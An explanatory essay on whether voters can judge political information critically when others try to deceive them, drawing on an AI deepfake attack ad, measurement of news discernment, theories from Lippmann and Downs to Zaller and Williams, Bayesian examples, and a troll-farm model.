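# Can Voters Judge Information Critically When Others Are Trying to Deceive Them?

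## What the question asks and how answers are measured

Voters choose between parties and policies largely based on what they are told. Few can audit a budget or visit a war zone, so they rely on politicians, journalists, friends and, increasingly, software. Some of these sources gain by misleading voters. Political theorists have argued for a century about whether ordinary citizens can cope with this, and since the 1940s social scientists have tested parts of the question with surveys and experiments. Their results often seem to conflict, partly because researchers have used the same name for different abilities.

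### One ad, four abilities

In October 2025, in the third week of a US government shutdown, the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans published a 30-second online ad. WYSO's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) describes how it shows Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, grinning and repeating "Every day gets better for us". The footage is a deepfake, a realistic AI-made video of something that did not happen. According to the news site NOTUS, the Republican committee put a small watermark in the bottom right corner. Schumer did say those words, which Newsday (2025) traced to a print interview with Punchbowl News in which he had suggested that a longer shutdown would help the Democrats politically.

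Suppose an undecided voter in Ohio sees this ad on her phone. To handle it well, she needs at least four abilities, and she may have only some of them.

The voter has to tell true from false, and the answer differs between parts of the ad. Schumer did say the sentence, but the footage of him saying it with a grin is invented. She would therefore be partly wrong to judge the whole ad either real or fake.

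She also has to give each source the right amount of trust. She cannot verify the quotation from the video alone, but she can ask who is showing it to her and what they stand to gain. Psychologists call such checks on what others tell us epistemic vigilance. A party committee wants its opponent to look bad but risks embarrassment if it invents a quotation, so she might believe the words are real and doubt the tone. Trusting too little is also a mistake, because if she dismisses both the outlet that printed the interview and the outlets that exposed the video, she has nothing left to check the ad against.

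Resisting persuasion that rests on bad grounds is also a separate matter. Our voter may know that the footage is synthetic and still come away disliking Schumer more because of the grin. The quotation gives her some reason to think that Schumer was weighing party advantage, but the grin isn't evidence of anything. She would also be making a mistake if she ignored the quotation, because resisting bad grounds in this sense includes responding to good ones.

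Finally, she has to vote in line with her own aims. If she cares most about the price of health insurance, that means voting for the party whose policy would lower it, regardless of Schumer's expression in the video. She could do this by following the party label even if the video fooled her completely, and she could still vote against her own interests after spotting every fake that election season.

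### Propaganda, disinformation and selective truth

Ads like this one have become common. Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that more than 200 had been counted in the 2026 US campaign, and that there were no federal rules on their use. There is less agreement on what to call them. Misinformation and disinformation are both false or misleading content, but disinformation is spread with intent to deceive. The European Commission makes a similar distinction, although its definition of disinformation also includes content spread for economic or political gain. In *Structured expert elicitation on disinformation, misinformation, and malign influence* (2024), 42 experts largely agreed on definitions of this kind. The 150 academics who answered *A survey of expert views on misinformation* were more divided about whether intent should matter.

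Intent is a difficult criterion because outsiders can rarely see it. The European Digital Media Observatory's 2024 report *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* acknowledges that telling deliberate from inadvertent deception is in many cases difficult or even impossible. A clip can also change category as it spreads, such as when a campaign worker posts it knowing that it misleads and someone who believes it then shares it.

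Propaganda is a wider term. It covers organised communication meant to move opinion for the sender's own ends, whether the content is true, false or selective. Some philosophers want a narrower definition. Bonard and colleagues (2024), in *The Defectiveness of Propaganda*, object that a very broad definition would include a scientist's honest efforts to convince her colleagues. They defend the philosopher Sheryl Tuttle Ross's account, which requires propaganda to carry an "epistemically defective" message, one that is false, misleading or tied to other beliefs in ways the evidence does not warrant. Stanley (2016), in *Precis of How Propaganda Works*, takes the opposite view and counts some art and rhetoric of the American civil rights tradition as propaganda in a good cause. The broad definition is more useful for studying voters, because researchers usually want to find out whether a given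 campaign misleads people.

Accurate content can deceive too. Bonard and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Douglas Walton, in which a national news service reports the battle where its army lost few soldiers and omits the one where it lost many. In a similar case, an army has fought ten battles and lost eight, and the news service accurately reports only the two victories. A listener who takes the broadcasts for a fair sample will conclude that the war is going well. Fact-checking does not help her, because every report is accurate. If she knew that there had been ten battles and that the editors announce every victory and no defeat, she could infer the eight defeats. Skill at telling true from false is nearly useless here, and she mainly needs to know how far to trust the source. Partisan media can mislead in the same way through partisan coverage filtering, which means reporting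 the facts that help one side and leaving out those that hurt it.

An adversarial information environment is a setting in which some sources benefit from misleading the audience and adapt to its defences. This adaptation distinguishes it from a merely confusing environment. For example, when voters learn to spot fake videos by looking for stiff lips, a campaign studio can fix the lips. A skill that works against this year's fakes may therefore fail against next year's, and an experiment that uses a fixed set of old headlines will not detect the decline.

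### What the numbers mean

In the most common experiment on the first ability, people see a mix of true and false headlines and judge how accurate each one is. Counting right answers is a poor way to score this, as *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* explains, because if there are ten true and ten false headlines, someone who believes all of them gets ten right and so does someone who believes none.

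Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, used two scores instead. Discernment is the average rating of true news minus the average rating of false news. Scepticism bias is the error on true news minus the error on false news, where each error is the distance between the average rating and its ideal value. A positive scepticism bias means that people err more by rejecting true news than by accepting false news. The table gives invented ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a group of readers before and after a warning about fake news.

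| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of true headlines (ideal: 100) | 70 | 55 |
| Average rating of false headlines (ideal: 0) | 40 | 25 |
| Discernment | 30 | 30 |
| Error on true headlines | 30 | 45 |
| Error on false headlines | 40 | 25 |
| Scepticism bias | −10 | +20 |

The readers grew more suspicious of everything but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. A study that had tested only false headlines would have reported a success, because belief in them fell by 15 points. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) cites experts who feared that AI-made campaign ads would likewise make voters start to doubt real material.

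Discernment is also a flawed measure. Altay and Pfänder note in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation* that a simple difference between ratings mixes up sensitivity, the ability to separate true from false, with response bias, the general readiness to say "true". Suppose readers give yes-or-no answers, and one accepts 50% of true headlines and 16% of false ones, a gap of 34 points. A stricter reader accepts 16% of the true and 2.3% of the false, a gap of under 14. Signal detection theory, a statistical method for separating skill from caution, converts each percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, and subtracts the position for false headlines from the position for true ones. The first reader gets 0 − (−1) = 1 and the second gets −1 − (−2) = 1. By this measure they are equally skilled, but the second needs more evidence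 before accepting a headline. Where Pfänder and Altay had the raw data to make this correction, their main findings held: people tell true news from false fairly well, and lean somewhat towards doubt.

Persuasion studies measure how far a message moves people's answers, and they often report the result in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. Cohen's d is one effect size reported this way. If support for a policy averages 50 on a 100-point scale, with an SD of 25, and an ad raises the average to 52.5, the effect is 2.5 divided by 25, or 0.1 SD. That would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In a like-minded group with an SD of 10, the same 2.5 points would be an effect of 0.25 SD, so SD effects from different samples are not always comparable.

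Effects on votes are easier to understand in percentage points. If 48% of people who did not see an ad back a candidate and 50% of those who saw it do, the effect is two percentage points. Near an even split, the SD of a yes-or-no choice is about 50 points, so this effect is only 0.04 SD, which psychologists would call small. Yet if the ad reached everybody and the other side did not respond, it would shift the margin in a two-candidate race by four points, which can decide an election.

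A campaign's message often does not reach everyone it is meant for. Suppose canvassers draw up a list of 1,000 voters and speak to 250 of them. Turnout is 52% on the list and 50% in a similar group that the canvassers left alone. The intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being on the list whether or not anyone answered the door, is two percentage points. If being on the list changed nothing for the 750 whom nobody reached, the effect on the other 250 was 2 ÷ 0.25, or eight points. Comparing the 250 with the 750 would be a mistake, because people who open the door to canvassers probably differ from those who don't, and may well vote more anyway.

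A researcher who finds that viewers of a partisan channel hold partisan views cannot tell from this alone whether the channel persuaded them or they chose it because they already agreed. Random assignment solves this problem. When a coin toss decides who gets the message, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including traits no one thought to measure, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the message. Pfänder and Altay caution that they cannot make firm causal claims about most of the features they compared, such as headline format, because these varied between studies. The exception was whether a headline suited the reader's politics, which experimenters had varied within 31 samples.

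Researchers cannot randomly assign a television channel to some regions of a country and not others, so they use natural experiments, in which an accident of circumstance determines who receives it. If a ridge blocks the signal from some villages but not from their neighbours, for example, a researcher can compare how the two groups vote. The comparison shows the channel's effect only if the ridge does not affect votes in any other way, such as by cutting the villages off from roads and jobs.

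These tools measure some of the four abilities better than others. Headline tests measure the first well. A persuasion effect shows that a message swayed voters, but to learn whether it swayed them on bad grounds, researchers must also judge what it gave them good reason to believe. It is harder still to measure whether people voted in line with their aims, because researchers must establish what those aims were.

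### Lippmann's doubt and Dewey's reply

In *The phantom public*, the American journalist Walter Lippmann (1925) argued, without measuring voters' judgment, that citizens lack the time to follow public affairs. He compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row who knows that events on the stage affect him but can barely stay awake. The civics textbooks he had been reading called for students to follow an endless list of problems, including city, labour and banking problems, but gave no rule for choosing between, say, the Brooklyn subways and the Manchurian Railway on a given day. Public affairs were his profession, yet he wrote that he could not keep up either, and that he had met no one, from presidents to professors, who came close to the "omnicompetent citizen" of democratic theory. He argued that more schooling would not fix this, because the problems change faster than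 teachers can teach them. Good character would not fix it either, because a conscientious voter still has to know what a tariff does. Lippmann thought the citizen's task was impossible even without deception, which only adds to it.

*The “Lippmann-Dewey Debate” and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat* (Schudson, 2008) argues that later scholars wrongly turned Lippmann into an enemy of democracy. Lippmann attributed incompetence to being an outsider to a subject, and he thought everyone was an outsider on most subjects. He believed experts should supply facts to officials and stay out of policy, while the public should step in occasionally, chiefly at elections, to say yes or no.

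The philosopher John Dewey reviewed Lippmann's books warmly and then answered them in lectures that he published in 1927. Lippmann never replied, so their famous debate is largely an invention of the 1980s and 1990s, as Schudson shows, though the two did disagree. In *The Problem of Method*, Dewey (1927) argued that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they serve. He compared citizens to the wearer of a shoe, who knows where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Citizens don't have to investigate for themselves, he argued, but only to judge what other people's findings mean for their common concerns. He thought critics underrate this ability because they observe it under bad conditions, and that nobody can say how well the public might judge until open inquiry replaces secrecy and propaganda.

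For this question, the weakest step in Dewey's argument is the last one, which makes the public's competence depend on clearing away propaganda. In an adversarial information environment, the propaganda stays. His analogy of the pinching shoe is also limited. A tenant knows that her rent has gone up, but she can't tell from the increase alone whether landlords, immigrants or interest rates caused it, and rival propagandists dispute exactly that.

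### From all-powerful media to limited effects

Both men were writing when many observers credited the mass media with enormous power. *From Panic to Policy* (Wilde, 2024) traces this belief to Lippmann and others who had helped rally Americans behind the First World War and who thought the public was easy to manipulate. The publicist Edward Bernays praised "the engineering of consent" as a service to society. In *Theory of Political Propaganda*, the political scientist Harold Lasswell defined propaganda as the technique of rearranging collective attitudes by means of "significant symbols". Later scholars mocked this outlook as the "hypodermic needle" model, in which the media inject opinions into a passive audience. That was partly unfair, because most writers credited with the model never explicitly argued for it (Krcmar, Ewoldsen and Koerner, *Political Communication*).

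*The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (Pooley, 2023) describes how the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his team studied voters in an Ohio community in 1940 and published the results four years later as *The People's Choice*. They found that few voters changed their minds. The media hardly ever converted anyone and mostly reinforced what people already believed. Personal contact seemed to work better, and the team proposed that media messages first reach "opinion leaders", who pass them on to their circles. By 1960 the sociologist Joseph Klapper had made reinforcement the centre of a general theory of limited effects, which held that people seek out messages that suit them and remember the parts they like.

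This finding is easy to overstate. Lazarsfeld's group told a series of sponsors, including wartime agencies, that media campaigns could work when paired with face-to-face appeals. Reinforcement also affects votes, since a misleading message that keeps a wavering supporter from leaving secures a vote without converting anyone. A voter who keeps her opinion when exposed to a lie may have seen through it, or she may have stopped listening to anyone, in which case true information won't change her mind either.

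### Why deliberation asks more than voting

Lippmann's voter has to say yes or no every few years. Deliberation, in which people decide together by exchanging reasons and may change their minds, requires much more. Dewey thought voting and deliberation belong together. He granted that majority rule by itself is as foolish as its critics charge, but argued that the need to win a vote forces people to consult and persuade one another first. Stanley states a demanding version of the deliberative ideal, in which citizens of a liberal democracy should consider every citizen's perspective when they argue for a policy.

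If her party's label tracks her interests, the voter in Ohio can get through an election with little skill at judging information. A false belief about the Schumer video need not spoil her choice, and stubbornness protects her from the next ad. In a public meeting about the shutdown, however, other people reason from her false belief. Stubbornness doesn't help her there, because she has to accept good reasons and reject bad ones, sometimes from the same speaker. She also has to tell honest opponents from manipulators, because treating every opponent as a propagandist shuts out the perspectives the meeting exists to hear.

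Listeners may miss manipulation in a discussion even if they check each sentence for truth. Stanley gives the example of the word "welfare" in American politics. A speaker who uses it seems to be talking about economic policy, but repeated association has tied the word to the belief that Black Americans are lazy.

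## Theories of how voters handle claims they cannot check

Lippmann thought voters failed at a task too big for anyone, while the economist Anthony Downs thought most of them had good reason not to attempt it. Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957) that a rational voter acquires information only while the next piece is worth more to her than what she must give up to get it.

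### Why a sensible voter might not bother to learn

Political information benefits a voter only if it improves her vote and that vote decides the election. Suppose the better party would leave her $5,000 richer, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of being decisive. Knowing for certain which party is better is then worth a twentieth of a cent to her, less than the value of the time it takes to read a headline. Everyone would gain from a well-informed electorate, but each voter gets that gain whether or not she informs herself. Downs concluded that most citizens act rationally when they stay ignorant.

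Downs allowed for exceptions, such as people who enjoy politics or want to influence other voters. The rest rely on free information from friends, the car radio or a newspaper at the barber's. Someone else has paid for that information, often someone with a side to promote. Downs pointed out that such persuaders provide only the facts that help their cause, so they can sway uncertain voters without lying.

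Ignorance of this kind ought to make people unsure. A voter who has never read about tariffs should tell a pollster that she doesn't know, yet many voters give confident answers and err in the same direction. The economist Bryan Caplan tried to explain this in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality* (2001). He treats irrationality as an ordinary good, which people consume more of when it does them less material harm. An importer who wrongly believes that all foreign goods are shoddy will lose money, but a voter who believes it loses almost nothing, because her vote won't set trade policy. In a passage that the blog Overcoming Bias quotes in *Is Your Rationality on Standby?*, Caplan describes people who believe whatever feels best but watch for questions on which a mistake would hurt them materially, and raise their standards for those questions.

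The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman thought Caplan had mistaken ignorance for irrationality. In *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he recalled a conference where economists agreed that foreign aid does great harm and then asked why Scandinavians keep paying for it. One suggestion was that Scandinavians know aid does harm but like how giving it makes them feel. Friedman's simpler explanation was that they did not know. A review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, likewise argues that someone who acts on her best understanding and turns out to be wrong is mistaken, not irrational. Caplan replied in *Why Not Irrationality* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that people can be irrational without believing what they know to be false. They only have to accept welcome conclusions hastily and resist unwelcome ones.

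Researchers can test this by paying people for correct answers. Payment should improve the answers of someone who can reason carefully but does so only when being wrong has consequences. It should do little for someone who has heard only one side. The test is imperfect because some people may give a partisan answer they never believed and drop it once money is at stake.

### Borrowing judgement from others

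If voters' errors are honest, how well they judge depends largely on whom they listen to. The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argued in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) that people can choose well while knowing very little, provided they can learn from someone who knows more. In their theory, a speaker persuades a listener who believes that the speaker is knowledgeable and shares her interests. Outside pressures, such as a penalty for lying or a good chance that someone will check the claim, can substitute for shared interests, so a juror may believe a witness she dislikes.

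Lupia studied California's 1988 vote on five competing ballot measures on insurance reform. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry favoured voted much as well-informed people did. Party labels can work the same way. Downs described ideologies as a shortcut that saves voters from comparing every policy, and argued that a party cannot abandon its ideology overnight without looking unreliable.

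The weakness of this theory is that a speaker can persuade voters just by seeming trustworthy, but voters learn from the speaker only if their trust is justified. Deceivers will try to forge the endorsements that voters trust, and the voters who rely on those endorsements most are the least able to check them.

### One scandal and two sources

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can show how far a voter should believe a report she cannot check. For example, a voter hears a rumour that a politician took a bribe, and she thinks one in five such rumours is true. A careful newspaper reports 90% of true scandals and 10% of false ones. Out of 1,000 rumours, 200 are true and 800 are false, so the newspaper prints 180 true stories and 80 false ones. When she reads one of these stories, she should raise her estimate that it is true from 20% to 180 ÷ 260, or about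 69%.

A gossip site also reports 90% of the true scandals, but it reports 70% of the false ones too. It prints 180 true stories and 560 false ones, so the chance that a story there is true is only 180 ÷ 740, or about 24%. The voter should barely change her initial estimate, because the site would probably have run the story even if it were false.

The table shows how many mistakes the voter makes over the 1,000 rumours if she turns against a politician whenever she thinks the scandal is more likely true than false.

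| What she reads | What she takes it for | Belief after a report | Innocent politicians condemned | Guilty politicians excused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Newspaper | 69% | 80 | 20 |
| Gossip site | Gossip site | 24% | 0 | 200 |
| Gossip site | Newspaper | 69% | 560 | 20 |
| Newspaper | Gossip site | 24% | 0 | 200 |
| Either | Worthless | 20% | 0 | 200 |

Readers make by far the most mistakes, 580, when they take the gossip site for the newspaper. Trusting nobody reduces the number to 200, which explains its appeal. But readers who rightly trust the newspaper make only 100 mistakes, and whenever readers who trust nobody make a mistake, they let off a guilty politician. A corrupt mayor who cannot refute the newspaper can therefore still escape by persuading people that all media lie.

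Voters can also ignore a newspaper's report because they don't know who wrote it. Suppose a friend forwards the story without naming its source, and the voter thinks it equally likely that the newspaper or the gossip site handled the rumour. The report then raises her belief to only 36%, so she ignores it.

Distrust may also stop people from learning whom to trust. Harkness (2020) describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at telling who deserved trust. She argues that people learn this skill by trusting others and sometimes being betrayed, so a person who trusts nobody misses this experience. Causation could also run the other way, since trusting others is less risky for people who judge character well.

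### Epistemic vigilance and the case against gullibility

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have evolved a set of mental mechanisms for telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, such as a newspaper from a gossip site. A speaker wants to produce some effect on the listener, and a lie may do this as well as the truth. If listeners usually lost by this, listening would not be worthwhile. Since people talk and listen constantly, they must calibrate their trust well enough for both sides to gain on average. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but only because each pays some attention to the others and watches more closely when somebody swerves.

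The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had found evidence that people automatically believe what they hear and doubt it only afterwards. His team showed participants statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to make an effort, because they could infer nothing from learning that a Monishna is not a star. Another team used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic belief.

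If people save their vigilance for claims that matter to them, as that defence holds, and Downs is right that a single voter gains almost nothing from having correct political beliefs, then she will be least vigilant about politics, where propagandists are most active.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, goes furthest in arguing that people are not gullible. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he argues that people carefully evaluate what others tell them and reject messages that clash with their existing beliefs. He accepts that advertising can shift sales between nearly identical brands of soda or toothpaste, but doesn't consider this gullibility, because the buyer loses nothing by following a small nudge. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* agrees, but adds that manipulators can exploit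 anyone who responds to minor cues. Similarly, a voter who finds two candidates about equally good has little to lose by following a nudge, but enough such voters can decide who governs.

Rejecting claims that conflict with one's beliefs protects a well-informed voter from lies, but it just as effectively keeps a misinformed voter from accepting the truth.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

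A voter can reject a message for conflicting with her views only if she notices the conflict. The political scientist John Zaller built *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) around this idea. In his model, a message changes someone's opinion only if she receives it (hears and understands it) and then accepts it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also reject more of those that conflict with their values, because they know enough to recognise the conflict. For example, a conservative may find an argument for a health bill sensible until she learns which party wrote the bill.

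Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10% of inattentive voters receive a campaign's message and 80% of those accept it, so 8% change their minds. Among moderately attentive voters, 50% receive it and 50% of those accept it, so 25% change their minds. Among the most attentive, 90% receive it but only 10% of those accept it, so 9% change their minds. The campaign would have the most effect on moderately attentive voters, and a study that compared only the most and least attentive would miss this effect.

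However, attentive voters resist claims along partisan lines, which leaves them open to claims from their own side. Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, cites a survey of American Republicans about the budget deficit during Bill Clinton's first term. The deficit had more than halved, yet moderately well-informed Republicans were more wrong about it than those who knew least about politics. Zaller's model can explain this if the better informed had heard more of what their party said about Clinton.

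The main objection to the model is that it barely accounts for the quality of an argument. In the model, a voter who changes her mind for a good reason looks the same as one persuaded by a slogan. Social media have also changed the model's first step, because a feed can show a political clip to someone who never looks for politics.

### Wanting to believe

Those Republicans may also have wanted to believe that a Democratic president was failing. In what psychologists call motivated reasoning, people unconsciously seek and assess evidence in ways that favour a conclusion they want. They may stop looking once they find support, set a higher standard for unwelcome evidence or trust whoever agrees with them. In a 1990 review of the experiments, which Williams summarises, the psychologist Ziva Kunda found that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a seemingly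 reasonable justification. They may give up a cherished view once the evidence against it becomes overwhelming.

It is hard to prove that voters believe something because they want it to be true, since a voter with no such wish can behave in much the same way. Two people, for example, come across an unfamiliar website and think there is a 50% chance that it is as reliable as the newspaper and a 50% chance that it is only as reliable as the gossip site. The website reports that a Democratic mayor took a bribe. A Democrat who had thought there was a 20% chance that the mayor took a bribe should now think there is a 26% chance that the site is as reliable as the newspaper. A Republican who had started at 60% should put that chance at 41%. Both have followed Bayes' rule without caring what the answer is, but they now disagree about the website as well as the mayor. To demonstrate motivated reasoning,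 an experiment has to separate what people want to be true from what they already thought was true.

Williams, a philosopher, acknowledges this rival explanation but thinks it cannot account for everything. He points to partisans who pay to avoid hearing the other side's arguments, which makes little sense for someone who only wants to know the truth. His own theory starts from Kunda's constraint that people need justifications for what they want to believe. When many people want to believe the same thing, commentators and media companies compete to supply rationalisations for it in return for money, attention or status. He compares them to defence lawyers, who vary in skill but all argue for the verdict their client has chosen.

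Such a market relies less on lies than one might expect. People cannot justify anything to themselves with a claim they know is false, and Williams argues that most media bias consists of true but selective reporting. An outlet that does sell falsehoods has to stop its customers from believing anyone who corrects those falsehoods. He gives the example of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who called government, academia, science and the media "the Four Corners of Deceit". This is like persuading the newspaper's readers in the scandal example that it is a gossip site.

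Williams describes his theory as speculative, and its hardest question is whether the audience's loyalties or the partisan media came first. He cites research finding that the slant of American newspapers follows the politics of their readers rather than their owners, as his theory implies. But he grants that partisan media probably also strengthen their audiences' loyalties. The more they do so, the less the audience's wishes explain, which brings his theory closer to one about propaganda.

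### Accurate sources that mislead

A partisan outlet can badly mislead voters without printing a false story. For example, two parties might each have 100 politicians, 20 of them corrupt. The outlet exposes 18 of the corrupt politicians in the rival party and 2 in the party it supports. A reader who takes the coverage for a fair sample will conclude that the rival party is nine times as corrupt, although the two are equally corrupt.

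She also misjudges what it means when the outlet has published nothing about a politician. The chance that he is corrupt is about 2% (2 in 82) if he belongs to the rival party, but about 18% (18 in 98) if he belongs to the outlet's own side. If she applies the 2% figure to both parties, she will underestimate corruption on the outlet's side and vote for corrupt politicians without realizing it.

Fact-checking doesn't help this reader, just as it didn't help the listener who heard only about her army's victories. If she knew that the outlet reports 90% of one side's scandals and 10% of the other's, she could divide 18 by 0.9 and 2 by 0.1 and estimate that each side had 20 scandals. Few readers could estimate these shares, but she could get a similar result by also reading an outlet with the opposite bias. Downs would expect her not to spend time on a second outlet, and Williams would expect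 her not to want to read it.

### Fake witnesses and troll farms

A deceiver can also fake agreement among sources. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here using odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The newspaper is nine times as likely to report a true scandal as a false one, so its report raises the odds to 9 to 4, or the 69% calculated earlier. If a second newspaper of the same quality investigates separately and also reports the scandal, the odds rise to 81 to 4, or 95%, provided that an error by one paper doesn't make an error by the other more likely. If the second paper merely copied the first, the voter should stay at 69%.

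Bad sources gain even more from appearing independent. Ten gossip sites that had each looked into the rumour separately would together raise the voter's belief to about 76%, but ten accounts that all repeat a single gossip site should leave it at 24%. A propagandist therefore only needs to open ten accounts and hide that one office runs them all, which is easier than imitating the newspaper.

Troll farms are groups of coordinated accounts that pose as ordinary people or reliable news sources. *Troll Farms* (Denter and Ginzburg, 2024) models a somewhat different form of deception, in which each voter sees one message and cannot tell whether it is genuine or a troll's imitation. The trolls work for the government, which may or may not be competent. They know each voter's politics and can choose how many of her genuine messages to replace and with what. Voters know all this and discount what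 they read, but the trolls still win votes.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. A voter thinks the government is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and will vote for it only if she is at least 60% sure it is competent. Genuine posts are favourable 90% of the time if the government is competent and 10% of the time if it is not. Without trolls, an incompetent government gets her vote 10% of the time. Trolls then replace some genuine posts with favourable fakes. They can replace up to 60% of the posts, and a favourable post will still leave her at least 60% sure that the government is competent. If they replace the full 60%, an incompetent government gets her vote 64% of the time.

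If genuine posts are less reliable, and are favourable 70% of the time under a competent government and 30% under an incompetent one, the trolls can replace only a third of them. The voter then supports the incompetent government 53% of the time. Denter and Ginzburg's main and surprising result is that trolls gain more when genuine information is better, because they exploit the trust that genuine posts have earned. In models where voters can tell a propagandist's messages from independent ones, better independent information makes manipulation harder. Voters are therefore vulnerable because they cannot tell the two apart, and more good journalism won't solve this if the trolls can imitate that too.

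Polarisation, by contrast, limits the trolls. If the voter had to be 80% sure that the government was competent before backing it, the trolls could replace only one post in seven, and an incompetent government would get her vote 23% of the time. Voters who underreact to all information are also hard to manipulate.

By contrast, the trolls send the government's supporters fake criticism of it. A supporter who has seen many invented scandals has reason to dismiss a real one. Denter and Ginzburg show that a troll farm could post on both sides of an argument even if its operator only wanted votes, although researchers who have found farms doing this often conclude that the aim is to sow conflict.

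In the model, voters know exactly how active the trolls are. Some voters may not know that trolls exist, and if the trolls can identify these voters, they win over all of them. The result about better information holds even if voters get some of their information offline, where trolls cannot reach it. It fails if trolls are too expensive for the government to use, in which case better information helps voters in the ordinary way. Each voter sees only one message, so the model leaves out the effect of several accounts repeating the same story.

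### Predictions that evidence can test

The theories overlap, but they lead to different expectations on points that researchers can measure.

| Theory | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational ignorance (Downs) | Voters know little beyond what reaches them free, and hold their views loosely | Voters with little information are confidently wrong in the same direction |
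| Rational irrationality (Caplan) | People answer political questions more accurately when they are paid to | Paid participants give the same wrong answers |
| Trusted shortcuts (Lupia and McCubbins) | Voters who know only where a familiar group stands choose much as informed voters do | Voters follow endorsements from groups whose interests oppose their own |
| Receiving, then accepting (Zaller) | A campaign moves moderately attentive voters most | Its effect rises or falls steadily with attention |
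| Motivated reasoning | People resist unwelcome evidence even when they find it plausible and trust its source | The resistance vanishes once researchers account for prior beliefs and trust |
| Epistemic vigilance (Sperber, Mercier and colleagues) | People rate true news above false news, and propaganda rarely changes firm beliefs | Implausible claims from unknown sources persuade many people on matters they care about |
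| Market for rationalisations (Williams) | Corrections change what partisans believe about a fact but not which party they support | Partisans abandon their party when they learn that its claims were false |
| Troll-farm model (Denter and Ginzburg) | Fake accounts sway moderates most, and do best where genuine posts are reliable | Fake accounts do best where people already distrust what they read online |

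## Experiments in which people judge whether news is true

If Sperber, Mercier and their colleagues are right about epistemic vigilance, people should rate true news as more accurate than false news. Researchers have tested this prediction hundreds of times, nearly always with the same task. Participants in an online survey each see about 20 headlines, often laid out like Facebook posts. Roughly half are false stories that fact-checking sites such as Snopes or PolitiFact have debunked, and the rest are true stories, mostly from mainstream outlets. Participants rate each headline's accuracy, for example on a scale from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate").

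### Most people can tell true headlines from false ones

Pfänder and Altay combined 303 comparisons of this kind from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, people rated true news 1.12 SD higher than false news, which is a large effect. If ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating of true news would be higher than about 87% of the ratings of false news. People rated true news higher in 298 of the 303 comparisons and, on average, in every country. Among the 42,074 people for whom Pfänder and Altay had individual answers, 80% rated true news above false news and 12% did the reverse, so a few very skilled readers do not explain the result.

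Participants also leaned slightly towards doubt, with a scepticism bias of 0.32 SD. This finding is less secure, because about a third of the comparisons did not lean that way. The bias was also 0.23 SD for plain text headlines but 0.56 SD for headlines shown with a picture and an opening sentence, as on Facebook, so some of the doubt may be about Facebook rather than about news. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled the raw answers from 31 American experiments and found no overall lean. Participants judged 68.5% of the true headlines and 67.2% of the false ones correctly. Guessing would get 50% right, so they did clearly better than chance but still misjudged about one headline in three.

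Most of the evidence comes from rich countries. Of Pfänder and Altay's participants, 54% lived in Europe, 34% in the United States and only 2% in Africa. Discernment was somewhat lower outside the United States (0.99 SD) than inside it (1.22 SD).

### Why doubting true news causes more mistakes

Pfänder and Altay illustrate their measures by putting all ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. On this scale, true headlines average 0.60 and false ones 0.36. These are average ratings, not the shares of headlines that people believed, but suppose for illustration that a reader accepts 60% of true stories and 36% of false ones. The table compares her mistakes in a typical experiment, where half the stories are false, with her mistakes in a news feed where 5% are.

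| Out of 1,000 stories | Experiment, half false | Feed, 5% false |
|---|---|---|
| True stories | 500 | 950 |
| False stories | 500 | 50 |
| True stories she rejects | 200 | 380 |
| False stories she accepts | 180 | 18 |
| True stories rejected for each false one accepted | 1.1 | 21 |

Her judgement is the same in both columns, but in the feed she rejects about 21 true stories for each false one she accepts. Rejecting every false story would prevent 18 of her mistakes, while accepting 62% of the true stories instead of 60% would prevent 19.

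The 5% share of false news is an assumption, and some people see much more. A simple count of mistakes also treats them all as equally harmful. A voter who believes a false report that her polling station has moved may lose her vote, while doubting a true report about a minister's travel expenses may do her no harm. However, the 380 rejected stories could include a true report about a corrupt mayor.

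### Readers mostly doubt the other side's news

To study partisanship, experimenters establish which party each headline favours, then compare how people rate news that suits their own side with how they rate news that suits the other. Pfänder and Altay found no measurable difference in discernment between the two (the gap was 0.08 SD, which could be due to chance). But participants were much more sceptical of news that suited the other side. Their bias towards disbelief was +0.58 SD for that news, compared with −0.20 SD for news that suited their own side, a slight lean towards belief that could also be due to chance.

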